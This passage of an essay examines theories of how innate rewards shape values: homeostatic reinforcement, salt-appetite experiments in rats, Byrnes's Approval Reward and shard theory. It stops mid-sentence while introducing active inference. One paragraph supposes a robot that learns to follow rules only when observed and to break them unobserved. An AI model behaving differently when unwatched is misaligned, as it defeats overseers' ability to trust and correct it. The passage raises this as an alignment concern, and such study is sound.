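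In the simple version, an animal that starves itself and then recovers gains nothing overall, but it also loses nothing, even though it might have died on the way. Falling from 10 to 2 gives a reward of −8, and climbing back gives 8. Discounting makes the episode a net loss. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the recovery comes ten steps later, the 8 is worth only about 2.8 at the start, so the total is about −5.2. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. They suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards at all.

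Digestion is slow, however, and a learner needs to know soon after eating whether the food was any good. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that taste provides a provisional estimate of the food's value, which signals from the gut later confirm or correct. In his model, a sweet taste adds a bonus to the prediction error at the first bite, and the same amount is subtracted when the gut signal arrives. If the bonus was 1 and digestion also yields 1, the two cancel and the animal has nothing more to learn. If the food was only sweetener, digestion yields 0, the final error is −1, and over many meals the animal learns that the food is worth nothing. Experimenters can separate the two stages by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach. According to Dayan, such work suggests that how much animals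 keep eating depends more on the gut signal than on the taste.

### A cue that rats had learned to avoid

The best evidence that the body's state directly enters the computation comes from a rat experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). Three levers could slide out of the cage walls. One appeared, along with a sound, just before a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before sugar water, and a third before nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

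After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers gave the rats drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. They then presented the levers without salt. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, and were no keener on the sugar lever than before. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt again.

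A stored value estimate cannot explain this. Fifty nasty squirts should have pushed the estimate for the lever well below zero, and nothing had happened since to raise it. A rat relying on that estimate should have kept away until it had tasted salt in its new state and found it good. Storing a separate estimate for each bodily state would not have helped, because these rats had never been in this state and so could not have formed an estimate for it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recomputes how attractive a cue is each time the animal meets it, combining what the animal has learned about the cue with the animal's current bodily state.

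Planning from memory would not have led the rat to the lever either, because its world model would have linked the lever to salt that had been disgusting every time. Salt must therefore be innately rewarding to an animal short of sodium. Keramati and Gutkin's formula correctly makes salt rewarding if the rat applies it to the salt it expects, because salt would raise a sodium level that is far below its set point. But a rat that had only stored its past homeostatic rewards would also have stayed away from the lever.

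The experiment used only about a dozen rats, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive. Earlier work supports the result, though. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes studies in which sodium-deprived rats sought out sour or bitter flavors that had once been mixed with salt, although they had never tasted salt while deprived. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond salt, because wild animals often run short of sodium and rats may have inherited a special readiness to seek salt.

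Dopamine reflects this computation. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond differently to salt depending on the animal's sodium balance. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models this kind of interaction by adding a drive to an ordinary reinforcement learner. But in the 2019 study, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for salt, so the craving does not seem to depend on dopamine there. We therefore can't compile a list of innate rewards just by recording what excites dopamine neurons.

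### Paying to know

Ruth would like to know whether Owen got the job abroad, even if the news will change nothing she does. Finding out would not bring any bodily level closer to its set point. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether people value such knowledge for itself. They asked 565 people to choose between pairs of gambles. Each gamble showed four stacks of coins, and the computer would pick one stack at random as the winnings. The color of the gamble showed whether the player would find out the result on that trial or just have the coins added to a total. The instructions made clear that finding out could not affect the winnings.

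People chose the informative gamble 69% of the time. On average they would give up 1 cent for the information, which was 17% of the expected winnings. One of four monkeys that played a similar game for juice would give up 16%. People paid more when the outcome was uncertain (1.06 cents), but they still paid 0.72 cents when all four stacks were the same, even though there was nothing to find out. The researchers suggest that some players wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. The effect of uncertainty was clear in all four monkeys, but in only about 12% of the people when the researchers analyzed each person separately.

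The researchers recorded from the monkeys' lateral habenula, a small, evolutionarily old brain structure that influences dopamine neurons. Many cells there tracked the combined value of the juice and information on offer. When the researchers passed a weak current through the habenula, the monkeys chose as if the offer in front of them had become less valuable. So the brain seems to value information and juice on the same scale.

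This shows that information can be rewarding without being useful, but not that the reward is innate. Finding out early usually helps people and monkeys in everyday life, so they could have learned to find information rewarding and carried that preference into a game where it was useless. Rats and pigeons also seek information of this kind, which makes an innate source more likely. A decisive test would be to raise animals where early news never helped them and see whether they still gave up other rewards to get it.

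### Sympathy and approval

Hunger and curiosity explain little about friendship. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and studies the brain's algorithms, has tried to extend the list of innate rewards to social and moral life. *Social drives 1* (2025) proposes that the brain has an innate reward function with dozens of terms, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good," and that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce the reward signals. Byrnes attributes four of the social terms to a single circuit, whose output depends on whether a person regards someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether she is being thought about by that other person.

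| | He isn't thinking about her | He is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| She sees him as a friend | *Sympathy Reward* when he seems happy | *Approval Reward* when he seems pleased with her |
| She sees him as an enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward* when he seems to suffer | *Provocation Reward* when she annoys him |

Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward turn negative when the friend seems unhappy or displeased. "Friend" here includes people she admires from a distance.

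Nobody has found this circuit. Byrnes inferred it from what he takes to be general principles of the brain and from everyday human behavior, and he still calls it "putative" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026).

In Byrnes's account, a person can receive a reward merely by thinking. If Ruth realizes on the bus home that a puzzling remark of Owen's was a compliment, she receives the reward at that moment. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why brains might work this way. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for a spider that someone believes is behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider triggered a negative reward, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain also learns which other thoughts are related to the sight of a spider, and that those thoughts then trigger real reward signals.

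This could explain why Ruth hopes Owen gets the job abroad, which simply enjoying his company does not. She finds the thought of him doing well there rewarding now, so she can come to hope for it even though she will get nothing from it when it happens.

If the thought of Owen suffering is unpleasant, Ruth can get rid of it by helping him or, awkwardly for this account, by thinking about something else. Byrnes accepts this, and says the puzzle is why people don't look away every time. He thinks this is partly because anxiety pulls their attention back, and partly because they enjoy imagining how compassionate they would seem to others, which is Approval Reward.

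### Pride and endorsed desires

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), Byrnes writes that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, but that it spreads to situations where a person only imagines what someone would think of her. He suspects that it triggers rewards thousands of times a day.

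Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with the more usual kind of reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following them, and not to mind breaking them unobserved. Approval Reward instead responds to the person's own thoughts, which she cannot hide from her own brain. When Ruth considers a lie that Owen would never discover, she may still imagine how it would look to him and find that unpleasant. If she tells the truth, she feels some pride. Byrnes thinks this is how people come to follow the norms of those they admire even when alone.

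He explains *endorsed* desires, the ones people are glad to have, in a similar way. Someone who wants candy but wishes she didn't has a desire she doesn't endorse. In his view, people endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those friends and idols could read minds, while most other innate rewards produce urges. He also uses approval to explain how people stick to long-range plans. Quintin Pope had likewise traced endorsement partly to feedback from other people, and Approval Reward would explain why people care about that feedback.

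It might also explain why Ruth's honesty can survive a few conversations that go badly. Owen may scowl at an awkward truth, but telling it still brings Ruth a small reward if she is thinking of someone who admires honesty. Her honesty would depend on her continuing to admire such people. Byrnes holds that desires fade once they stop predicting reward, so if everyone she looked up to came to find honesty ridiculous, we would expect hers to weaken over the years. Some people do change like this, but others keep a principle after losing every friend who shared it. Byrnes would have to say that they are thinking of some other admirer, perhaps one who is dead or imaginary.

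In his 2026 notes, Byrnes keeps both rewards but stresses how strongly they can conflict. Sympathy Reward on its own favors making people feel good, whatever they want for themselves. Taken to an extreme, it would favor strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward instead favors honesty and respect for people's wishes. If Owen were miserable and refused treatment, sympathy would give Ruth some motive to slip an antidepressant into his coffee, but imagining what he would say about it would give her a motive not to.

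He also describes two ways people come to take pride in something. A girl might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because older children admire such knowledge. Or she might love the films, and that love might become part of how she sees herself. In the second case, approval has less influence on what she is proud of.

Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether approval would keep people honest if they had no chance of getting caught, and he presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught, and that people with unchecked power over others often start behaving badly. The optimist replies that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never catch them.

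Byrnes infers that a future AI built on reinforcement learning would lack Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately included it, which nobody yet knows how to do. He is therefore trying to work out how it operates in humans.

### What would keep the list short?

A theorist could explain why Ruth keeps her promises by positing an innate reward for keeping promises. If she then broke one to spare Owen's feelings, he could add an innate reward for tact. With enough innate rewards, he could account for any values, including ones nobody has ever held. He would still be fitting a reward to whatever Ruth does, but now attributing it to her genes.

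A reader of *Social drives 1* asked Byrnes about several difficult cases, including envy of a friend, compassion for an enemy and guilt over something nobody will discover. Byrnes answered each one, suggesting, for example, that we can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two. The reader found the answers sensible but felt that Byrnes was adding parts to the model as he went. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of "post-hoc storytelling" and said that some of his answers were early guesses.

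He also doubted that psychological experiments would help much. If speakers with stage fright looked at their listeners' eyes more than other speakers did, he could say that eye contact causes stage fright, and if they looked less, he could say they were avoiding something too intense for them. He is right that he could easily explain either result, but this is at least as much a weakness in his account as in the experiment, because neither result would support a theory that fits both.

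Byrnes's list has also become shorter, which counts in his favor. Until about 2023 he thought envy was a social instinct. He now thinks a child who envies Sally her juice box feels the same frustration as a child who opens his own lunch and finds the juice missing. Explaining both cases with one reaction is better than positing a special reward for each, and he similarly derives four social rewards from one circuit. But a circuit with several adjustable settings can still fit many different observations.

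Ruth's honesty is weak evidence for Approval Reward because other theories predict it too. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed norm system, with mechanisms dedicated to learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for rules, and proposes that cultural evolution explains norms better. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is closer to Byrnes's view. It argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history and helped to pass norms on. Approval could reinforce norms whether people find it rewarding from birth or learn that good things follow from it.

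Better evidence would resemble the salt experiment, in which the rats had no chance to learn about salt in their new state. Researchers can't run quite the same test for approval, because a child has had years of praise and scolding by the time she can imagine what others think of her.

But researchers could look for the cells that Byrnes describes. If they exist, raising or lowering their activity should change how much someone cares about a friend's opinion without changing how hungry she is. Researchers could also compare people, since Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths may lack Approval Reward. If approval is the main source of norm-following, people who care little what others think of them should also take little pride in doing right when they are alone. If many of them were scrupulous in private, Byrnes would need another explanation, and adding a new innate reward just to provide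 one is what the objection warns against.

Comparing cultures can't conclusively show which rewards are innate. An innate reward should appear in every culture, but so should anything that everyone has reason to learn. For example, people in every culture avoid putting their hands in fire, but most of them could have learned that from a single burn.

Byrnes's spider example also implies that genes can make something rewarding only if they can specify a detector for it. Byrnes thinks that humans can innately detect other people by cues such as faces, ways of walking, the sound of speech and soft touch. It is hard to see how genes could specify a detector for a kept promise, which can look like almost anything, or for Owen, who did not exist when such detectors evolved. A theorist who accepts this limit can't count kept promises or Owen as innate rewards, and has to explain how Ruth came to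 care about them through much cruder rewards.

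## How could simple rewards grow into values?

If genes can make only simple things rewarding, such as a sweet taste or a friendly face, learning has to turn those rewards into concern for Owen or for honesty. In 2016, Kaj Sotala proposed one way this could happen. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave a more detailed account, called shard theory.

### Concepts with feelings attached

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, first criticizes the economist's notion of preference, which is based on what a person chooses, regardless of why. In a task called Less Is More, a child points to one of two trays and gets the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the two on the other tray, although they understand the rule. Going by their choices alone, we would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

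A record of preferences also gives no guidance when the world changes. Under American law, a landowner once controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the airplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. To see that landowners would lose little by this, someone would have to know why people cared about owning land, not just that they preferred to own everything above it.

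Sotala's alternative builds on value estimates. A learner can't form a separate estimate for every situation, so she needs to group situations with similar expected rewards. Sotala suggests that human concepts partly serve this purpose. He cites a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program formed similar internal representations of some screens that looked different but had similar expected scores.

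In his definition, human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person now values for their own sake. A good or bad feeling attached to each concept carries at least part of the value estimate. Such feelings seem to spread backward, as value estimates do in temporal-difference learning. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one.

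Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which keep their appeal when the original source of reward disappears, from instrumental ones, which lose it. Owen is an example of the first kind and the bus stop of the second. But Sotala doesn't explain what makes a concept intrinsically or instrumentally valued. If the feeling about Owen only stores a prediction of reward, it should fade once the rewards stop, as the feeling about the bus stop would. Sotala also acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and does not fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

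### Three assumptions about the brain

Shard theory tries to supply the missing steps between simple rewards and values. Udell (2022) writes in *Shard Theory* that the theory aims to explain how a learner's values depend on what reinforced it, in both people and artificial learners. Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain.

"The shard theory of human values" assumes that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out *locally random*. Genes lay out its regions and main connections, but experience shapes most of the fine wiring within each region. It also assumes that the brain learns by *self-supervised prediction*. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts. This builds a model of the world without requiring reward. Finally, it assumes that the brain does reinforcement learning. Innate circuits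 trigger reward, which makes the thoughts and actions that came before it more likely in similar contexts.

"Context" here includes what is going on in the brain as well as around the person. So the thought that there is juice in the next room can activate a tendency, just as the sight of juice can.

The assumption about the cortex applies only locally. Steven Byrnes, whose picture of the brain Pope and Turner largely adopted, thinks the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate. In his view, this wiring biases each region toward learning certain kinds of pattern, but the region still has to learn them.

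Some traits that look innate depend on experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. Segall and colleagues (1966) tested 16 societies and found that American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. The researchers suggested that growing up among square corners trains people to see the illusion. This finding makes it more plausible that experience shapes other parts of the cortex, but it only concerns vision, and shard theory depends on experience also shaping the concepts behind what people care about.

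### Why genes can't point to the idea of death

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that evolution couldn't have built in a fear of death directly. A child has no concept of death at birth. When she acquires one, it will involve some set of brain cells, but which cells will depend on her experiences. So genes can't specify in advance a circuit that makes her afraid when she thinks about death.

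Turner's argument comes from AI alignment. Suppose programmers want an AI to value trees. They might expect it to learn a concept of a tree, but before training they can't write code that will find that concept among millions of learned connections. Turner thinks the same problem applies to the genome and the human brain, so the genome can't directly detect that someone is thinking about her family, cheating on her partner or considering a cost she can't recover.

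The senses are different because their wiring is predictable. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to cells that carry signals from the eye, so that the detector triggers reward. Genes might also produce some apparently innate fears indirectly. A commenter on Turner's essay describes research suggesting that people's visual systems direct extra attention to shapes like snakes and spiders, which makes people more likely to learn to fear those animals.

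Turner argues that a genetically specified circuit couldn't rely on finding the concept of a person in one part of the brain, even if most people develop it in roughly the same place. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would monitor the wrong place, yet they care about others. This is a good argument against a circuit that relies on a fixed location, but as Turner recognizes, it doesn't rule out every other way of detecting a concept. He initially gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found another way to detect thoughts about other people. He later put the chance that genes detect several interesting kinds of thought at 8%, and then at 3%.

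One commenter proposes that a simple detector could help the brain identify a more complex concept. Newly hatched chicks follow roughly any large moving object that stays nearby, which is usually their mother. As they learn to recognize her, the learned concept can replace the crude detector. The chicks may become attached to a human or a glider if one is there instead.

Turner replies that this begins with something the chick can see, so the genome never has to locate a concept. He is right, but the chick's behavior fits two explanations. The detector might trigger reward, which then strengthens whatever keeps the chick near its mother. Or it might attach directly to the chick's concept of its mother and influence decisions from then on without involving reward. Shard theory needs the first explanation to be the usual one.

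### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. They suppose her genes built a circuit that triggers reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. One day she happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and drink from it. The reward reinforces what she just did, so she becomes more likely to reach for a pouch when one is in front of her.

At this stage, she has only a reflex. A pouch behind her doesn't affect what she does, because without a world model she doesn't know it is there.

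Meanwhile, the baby is building that world model through prediction. Soon she can remember that the juice is behind her. She happens to turn around, sees it, and the old reflex makes her reach for it. The reward strengthens both the reaching and the turning. Since she turned while she had the thought "juice behind me", she becomes more likely to turn when she has that thought again. Her tendency to get juice now depends on what she believes about the room as well as what she sees.

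She can then begin to plan. By predicting what she will sense next, she has already learned what tends to follow when she moves her arms or head. She may now form tendencies such as making a movement when she expects it to bring juice into view. These tendencies lead to more juice, so reward strengthens them too. Over many repetitions, some of them start to work together as a group, which Pope and Turner call a *shard*.

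The baby is also forming other shards, and they can conflict. If she turns toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back again, she gets neither, so learning favors settling on one plan. Pope and Turner call this process "bidding", in which each shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely.

They don't give a formula for bidding, but a simple version might add up each shard's influence:

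| Plan | Juice shard | Friendly-adult shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl to the juice | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Crawl to the adult | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Show the adult the juice | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The juice shard favors going straight to the juice, but the baby shows the juice to the adult. A plan can win overall even if no single shard favors it most.

A simpler kind of competition may be very old. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* describes how lampreys, a primitive group of fish, choose what to do. Different brain regions promote mating, fleeing or tracking prey, and the striatum lets the strongest signal through and holds back the others. But in the example above, selecting the strongest signal would send the baby straight to the juice. So for shard theory to be right, people must have some way of combining influences, which the lamprey example doesn't explain.

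### Why the baby values juice and not reward

Pope and Turner argue that the baby learns to seek juice rather than the reward signal because credit assignment can strengthen only thoughts and tendencies that were active and helped to bring about the reward. When the baby turned around, she was thinking about the juice, not about activating a sugar circuit in her brain, which she didn't know she had. The reward therefore strengthened her tendency to make plans about juice. Pope and Turner use the same reasoning to explain why adults mostly don't want to wirehead, or trigger the reward signal directly.

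This depends on what the baby was thinking about at the time, just as the effect of Owen's laugh depended on what Ruth was thinking about. If the baby had been thinking about the crinkly pouch, she might have come to want the pouch. Shard theory gives reason to expect that a learned desire will be about something in her world model, but not that it will be about juice.

The theory partly explains how someone could come to value something for its own sake, a question Sotala left open. Suppose Ruth's past rewards strengthened the thought that Owen should be doing well. She can then choose between plans by comparing how they would turn out for Owen, without predicting any reward for herself. That could be enough to make her hope he gets the job abroad.

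However, this doesn't explain why Ruth's concern for Owen would last. Suppose a manufacturer takes all the sugar out of the baby's juice. The baby still reaches for it because of her juice shard, but she gets less reward than before and gradually loses interest. Her desire was for juice, but it still depended on sugar. Ruth's concern might fade in the same way if Owen moved away and nothing about him triggered reward any longer. A defender could say that Ruth would notice this and call him to keep the friendship alive. That is plausible if she can foresee her own indifference and dislikes the prospect, but then the theory has to explain why she dislikes it.

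Pope and Turner use "value" for any contextual influence on decisions, a broad definition that Pope defended on AXRP. By that definition, even the baby's reflex is an early sort of value. Byrnes would rather call these influences "desires". He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbor Dani, and points out that people don't need a separate gene for each of the thousands of things they like. Shard theory is most convincing about desires like these, because it is easier to show how someone came to want juice than how she came to hold a principle that goes against her own interests.

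### Do its explanations make predictions?

Pope and Turner apply shard theory to several puzzles about human behavior, including why people help those nearby more readily than those far away. Many people who would ruin their shoes to save a child from a pond don't donate the price of the shoes to save a child abroad. According to the theory, this is because most of the rewards that built their concern for others came when they could see the person they were helping, and a child in a pond resembles those occasions much more closely than a charity's appeal does.

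This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit easily with Ruth's concern for Owen after he moves abroad. To explain why people neglect distant children, we have to assume that a shard weakens as situations become less like the ones in which it formed, but to explain Ruth's hope, we have to assume that her concern extends to a city she has never seen. These could both be true, since she has a rich idea of Owen and almost none of the child. But unless the theory can specify how far a shard will extend before we see what a person does, we are choosing how far it extends to fit each case.

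The same problem arises with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know this. In the best-known version, about 65% continued to the highest level. When the man was in the same room, 40% did. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, about 21% did.

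Shard theory accounts for the direction of these changes. The experimenter's presence activates tendencies to obey, which schools and parents have reinforced, while the victim's presence activates tendencies to avoid hurting people. But these results were decades old when Pope and Turner wrote, and almost anyone would expect a visible victim to arouse more sympathy. The theory could also have explained the opposite result, for example by supposing that the victim's presence reminded volunteers of classrooms. To make a prediction from the theory, we would need to measure each volunteer's history with authority and with other people's pain before the experiment, then say who would stop and when.

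In Pope and Turner's example of time inconsistency, many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate should not switch. If she multiplies value by γ for each day of delay, she prefers the $500 today only when γ is below about 0.99. In the later choice, she multiplies both amounts by a further γ³⁶⁵, so their order stays the same.

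In shard theory, an immediate payment strongly activates the shards built by past occasions of getting something right away, because it resembles those occasions more than a payment next year does. The theory similarly explains why someone might avoid the candy aisle in a supermarket. Seeing candy would activate her candy shard, so while that shard is inactive, she plans a route that will keep it inactive.

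But a simple formula also predicts the switch. Suppose people value a payment by dividing it by 1 + 0.02 × the number of days until it arrives. Today's $500 is then worth 500 and tomorrow's $505 about 495. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $500 is worth 60.2 and the $505 is worth 60.7, so the preference reverses. Shard theory explains the supermarket case better than this formula does, because seeing the candy makes it more tempting even if the shopper would have to wait equally long to eat it. An experiment could vary what people see while keeping the delay the same. However, finding that sight affects their choices would support many theories in which cues affect desire, including some without shards.

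Sunk costs are harder for the theory to explain. People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. If they learn this habit from human life, for example by being told to finish what they start, other animals should not show it. Yet in experiments pigeons have also persisted with a task when switching would have brought a better reward, and Pope and Turner acknowledge that this seems to contradict their view. They could still argue that pigeons learn to persist because continued pecking often brings food. Testing this would require birds that had never benefited from persisting.

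Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment is another difficulty for shard theory. All the rats' past experience should have built a shard that favored avoiding the salt lever, yet they approached it once they were short of sodium. Sotala cites an earlier experiment of this kind as evidence that feelings adjust to the body's state. They do, but past rewards can't have taught the rats this adjustment. Shard theory could add innate influences on decisions that don't depend on past reward, but it would then explain a smaller part of what animals want.

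Beliefs and existing aims can also change what someone learns from an experience. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits conditioning well but that it neglects these top-down influences. Suppose Ruth learns that Owen's kindness to her over the past year was part of a bet. Her feelings about hundreds of evenings might change at once, without her reliving any of them. Pope and Turner can allow that her world model changes what her shards favor, but they would have to explain how one belief can alter so many values so quickly.

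### The objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory gives genes too small a role, and Pope, Turner and Byrnes replied there. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 0.4 for political conservatism doesn't mean that genes account for 40% of one person's conservatism, and the same genes could have a different effect in another society.

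Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. If conservatism correlates at 0.65 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins, then in the simplest model its heritability is twice the difference, or 0.5. The twins' shared home accounts for another 0.15 of the variation, and the remaining 0.35 comes from experiences they don't share and from measurement error.

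Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined twin studies from 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same home usually had little effect. He puts political values at about 40% heritable and cites evidence that moral and religious values are heritable too. He doubts that a few simple rewards shared by everyone could produce heritable differences in such abstract values.

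He also notes that the heritability of many traits rises with age. One review he cites estimates the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood, and another study found that the heritability of helpful behavior rose between the ages of 2 and 7. He argues that heritability should instead fall with age if genes mainly set up a reward system before birth and experience then takes over.

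Pope replied that he had never meant to deny genetic influence. He guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variation in a given trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes affect values, and it makes no strong prediction about how much. Genes might affect values through innate rewards, or by changing how fast different parts of the brain learn. Turner compared this to mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution probably didn't build in any mathematics.

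Byrnes explains how heritability could rise with age. Suppose Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she can't hold such views as a child because she never hears them. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across ideas that suit her. Her genes therefore affect her politics more at 30 than at 10. Byrnes says he doesn't know what sort of innate reward could have this effect. He also expects innate rewards to change as the body develops, as sex drive does at puberty.

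These replies answer the objection that heritable values must be innate concepts. A person might inherit a stronger response to other people's distress and become a pacifist, without inheriting the idea of pacifism. But the replies also show that heritability can't support shard theory, because an average heritability of 0.2 or 0.7 would have fit the theory as well as 0.49 does.

The shared home has only a small effect on values, which is harder for a theory that relies on past rewards to explain. Parents control many of the rewards in a child's early life, so we might expect children they raise together to end up with similar values. Pope and Turner could answer that siblings have different friends, or that the same praise triggers more reward in one child than in another. Either could be right, but then the rewards that shape values would have to be mostly ones that siblings don't share,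 or ones whose effects depend heavily on the child's genes.

Miller also objected to Turner's argument about the genome. He argued that evolution built spines and immune systems without scanning finished ones, and he saw no reason it couldn't build a fear of death. Pope replied that Turner's argument concerns what a genetically specified circuit can do inside a brain that learns. A spine forms in a predictable place in every healthy embryo, whereas the idea of death may form differently in each child and may not form for years.

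Turner agrees that evolution made people good at avoiding death. He denies only that genes specify a circuit that becomes active exactly when a person thinks about death. Miller finds this distinction unhelpful because evolution can produce the right behavior in other ways. Jumping spiders, for instance, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. But the distinction matters for explaining how values develop. Extra eyes can keep a spider alive without giving it the concept of death that a person needs to fear a diagnosis.

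### Older goals in the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, makes a different objection to Turner's essay. Long before animals had a cortex, they regulated their bodies, found food and avoided danger. Even organisms without nervous systems do much of this. Animals therefore already had circuits that specified many goals, and evolution could connect the cortex's new learning system to them. Much of the connection would run through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state.

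Hunger shows how this could work. The older circuits do the complicated work of detecting a need for energy. The cortex learns to predict their signals, and so learns which things in the world cause or relieve hunger. This links its concept of food to the older goal without the genome having to find that concept. Kulveit thinks the same process extends to much more complex ideas. For example, merely imagining a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon can cause a bodily fear response.

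Turner accepted that his essay should have considered these older circuits more carefully, but he asked what evidence there was that the genome could reach abstract concepts through them. The example of the stranger suggests that both are partly right. Genes didn't specify the concept of an armed stranger in advance, so Turner is right about where it came from. But once the person had learned the concept, it could activate an old circuit and affect what she did. Byrnes's example of the spider behind the sofa is similar.

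This gives learning a richer starting point than the sugar circuit alone. A shard theorist can count hunger, fear and attachment among the innate sources of reward, which would still leave the theory much to explain. But if those older systems also guide behavior directly, we can't assume that every value began as a tendency that reward strengthened.

### Many desires and no restraint

In shard theory, people hold many values that formed in different situations, and none of them has full control. This is a proposed explanation for why people seldom pursue one aim ruthlessly at everyone else's expense. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes lists shard theory among the explanations he finds "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying", and offers Approval Reward instead.

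There is good reason to doubt that having many values is enough. Suppose Owen's brother wants money, good food, attractive company and a reputation for wit. He may often have to compromise between these desires, but none of them gives him a reason not to steal from Owen. Adding a shard for Owen's welfare would give him one, but then that value would explain his restraint, rather than the number of shards. Shard theory would need to show why most people's reward histories produce values of this kind.

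CHAI's example of a friend's smile is a start, if the smile triggers reward. Someone who has found it rewarding to make her friends happy may form plans that take their happiness into account. But a salesman can also find a customer's smile rewarding and learn only to be charming. The difference may lie in which thoughts the reward strengthens, or in a further reward from how he imagines others would see him. Pope and Turner allow for the first possibility but don't say when it will happen.

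### What Pope and Turner leave out

Pope and Turner present the juice story as a detailed speculation about a simple value. They say their account leaves out several ways people acquire more complex values. It doesn't cover moral reflection, in which someone considers her values together and decides one should give way. It also leaves out imitation, cultural learning and conditioned reinforcers, which are secondary rewards such as money.

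Pope and Turner give the example of someone who sends a text message while drunk and is embarrassed the next day. Evolution can't have built a detector for embarrassing text messages, yet the embarrassment seems to act like a negative reward and make the person less likely to do it again. Pope and Turner say they don't yet understand how this works.

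## Can values be predictions instead of rewards?

In Pope and Turner's story, the baby knows where the juice is because of prediction and wants it because of reward. Byrnes similarly holds that the brain builds its world model through prediction and its desires through a separate reward signal. Supporters of *active inference* think the brain doesn't need a separate reward signal. In their theory, an organism predicts that it will be fed and warm, and acts to make those predictions come true.

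Ruth's concern for Owen would then be a kind of expectation, and explaining it would not require reward. Her model of the world would include Owen doing well, and she would help him when he is miserable because his misery conflicts with that model.

### Acting to make a prediction true

The theory comes mainly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) starts from the fact that an animal can live only in a narrow range of conditions. A fish has to stay in water, so being on land is a very improbable state for it. The paper measures improbability by *surprise*, which the animal doesn't have to feel. Surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of a sensation under the animal's model of the world. A sensation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise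 of about 4.6.

An animal can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can calculate a related quantity:

free energy = surprise + *D*

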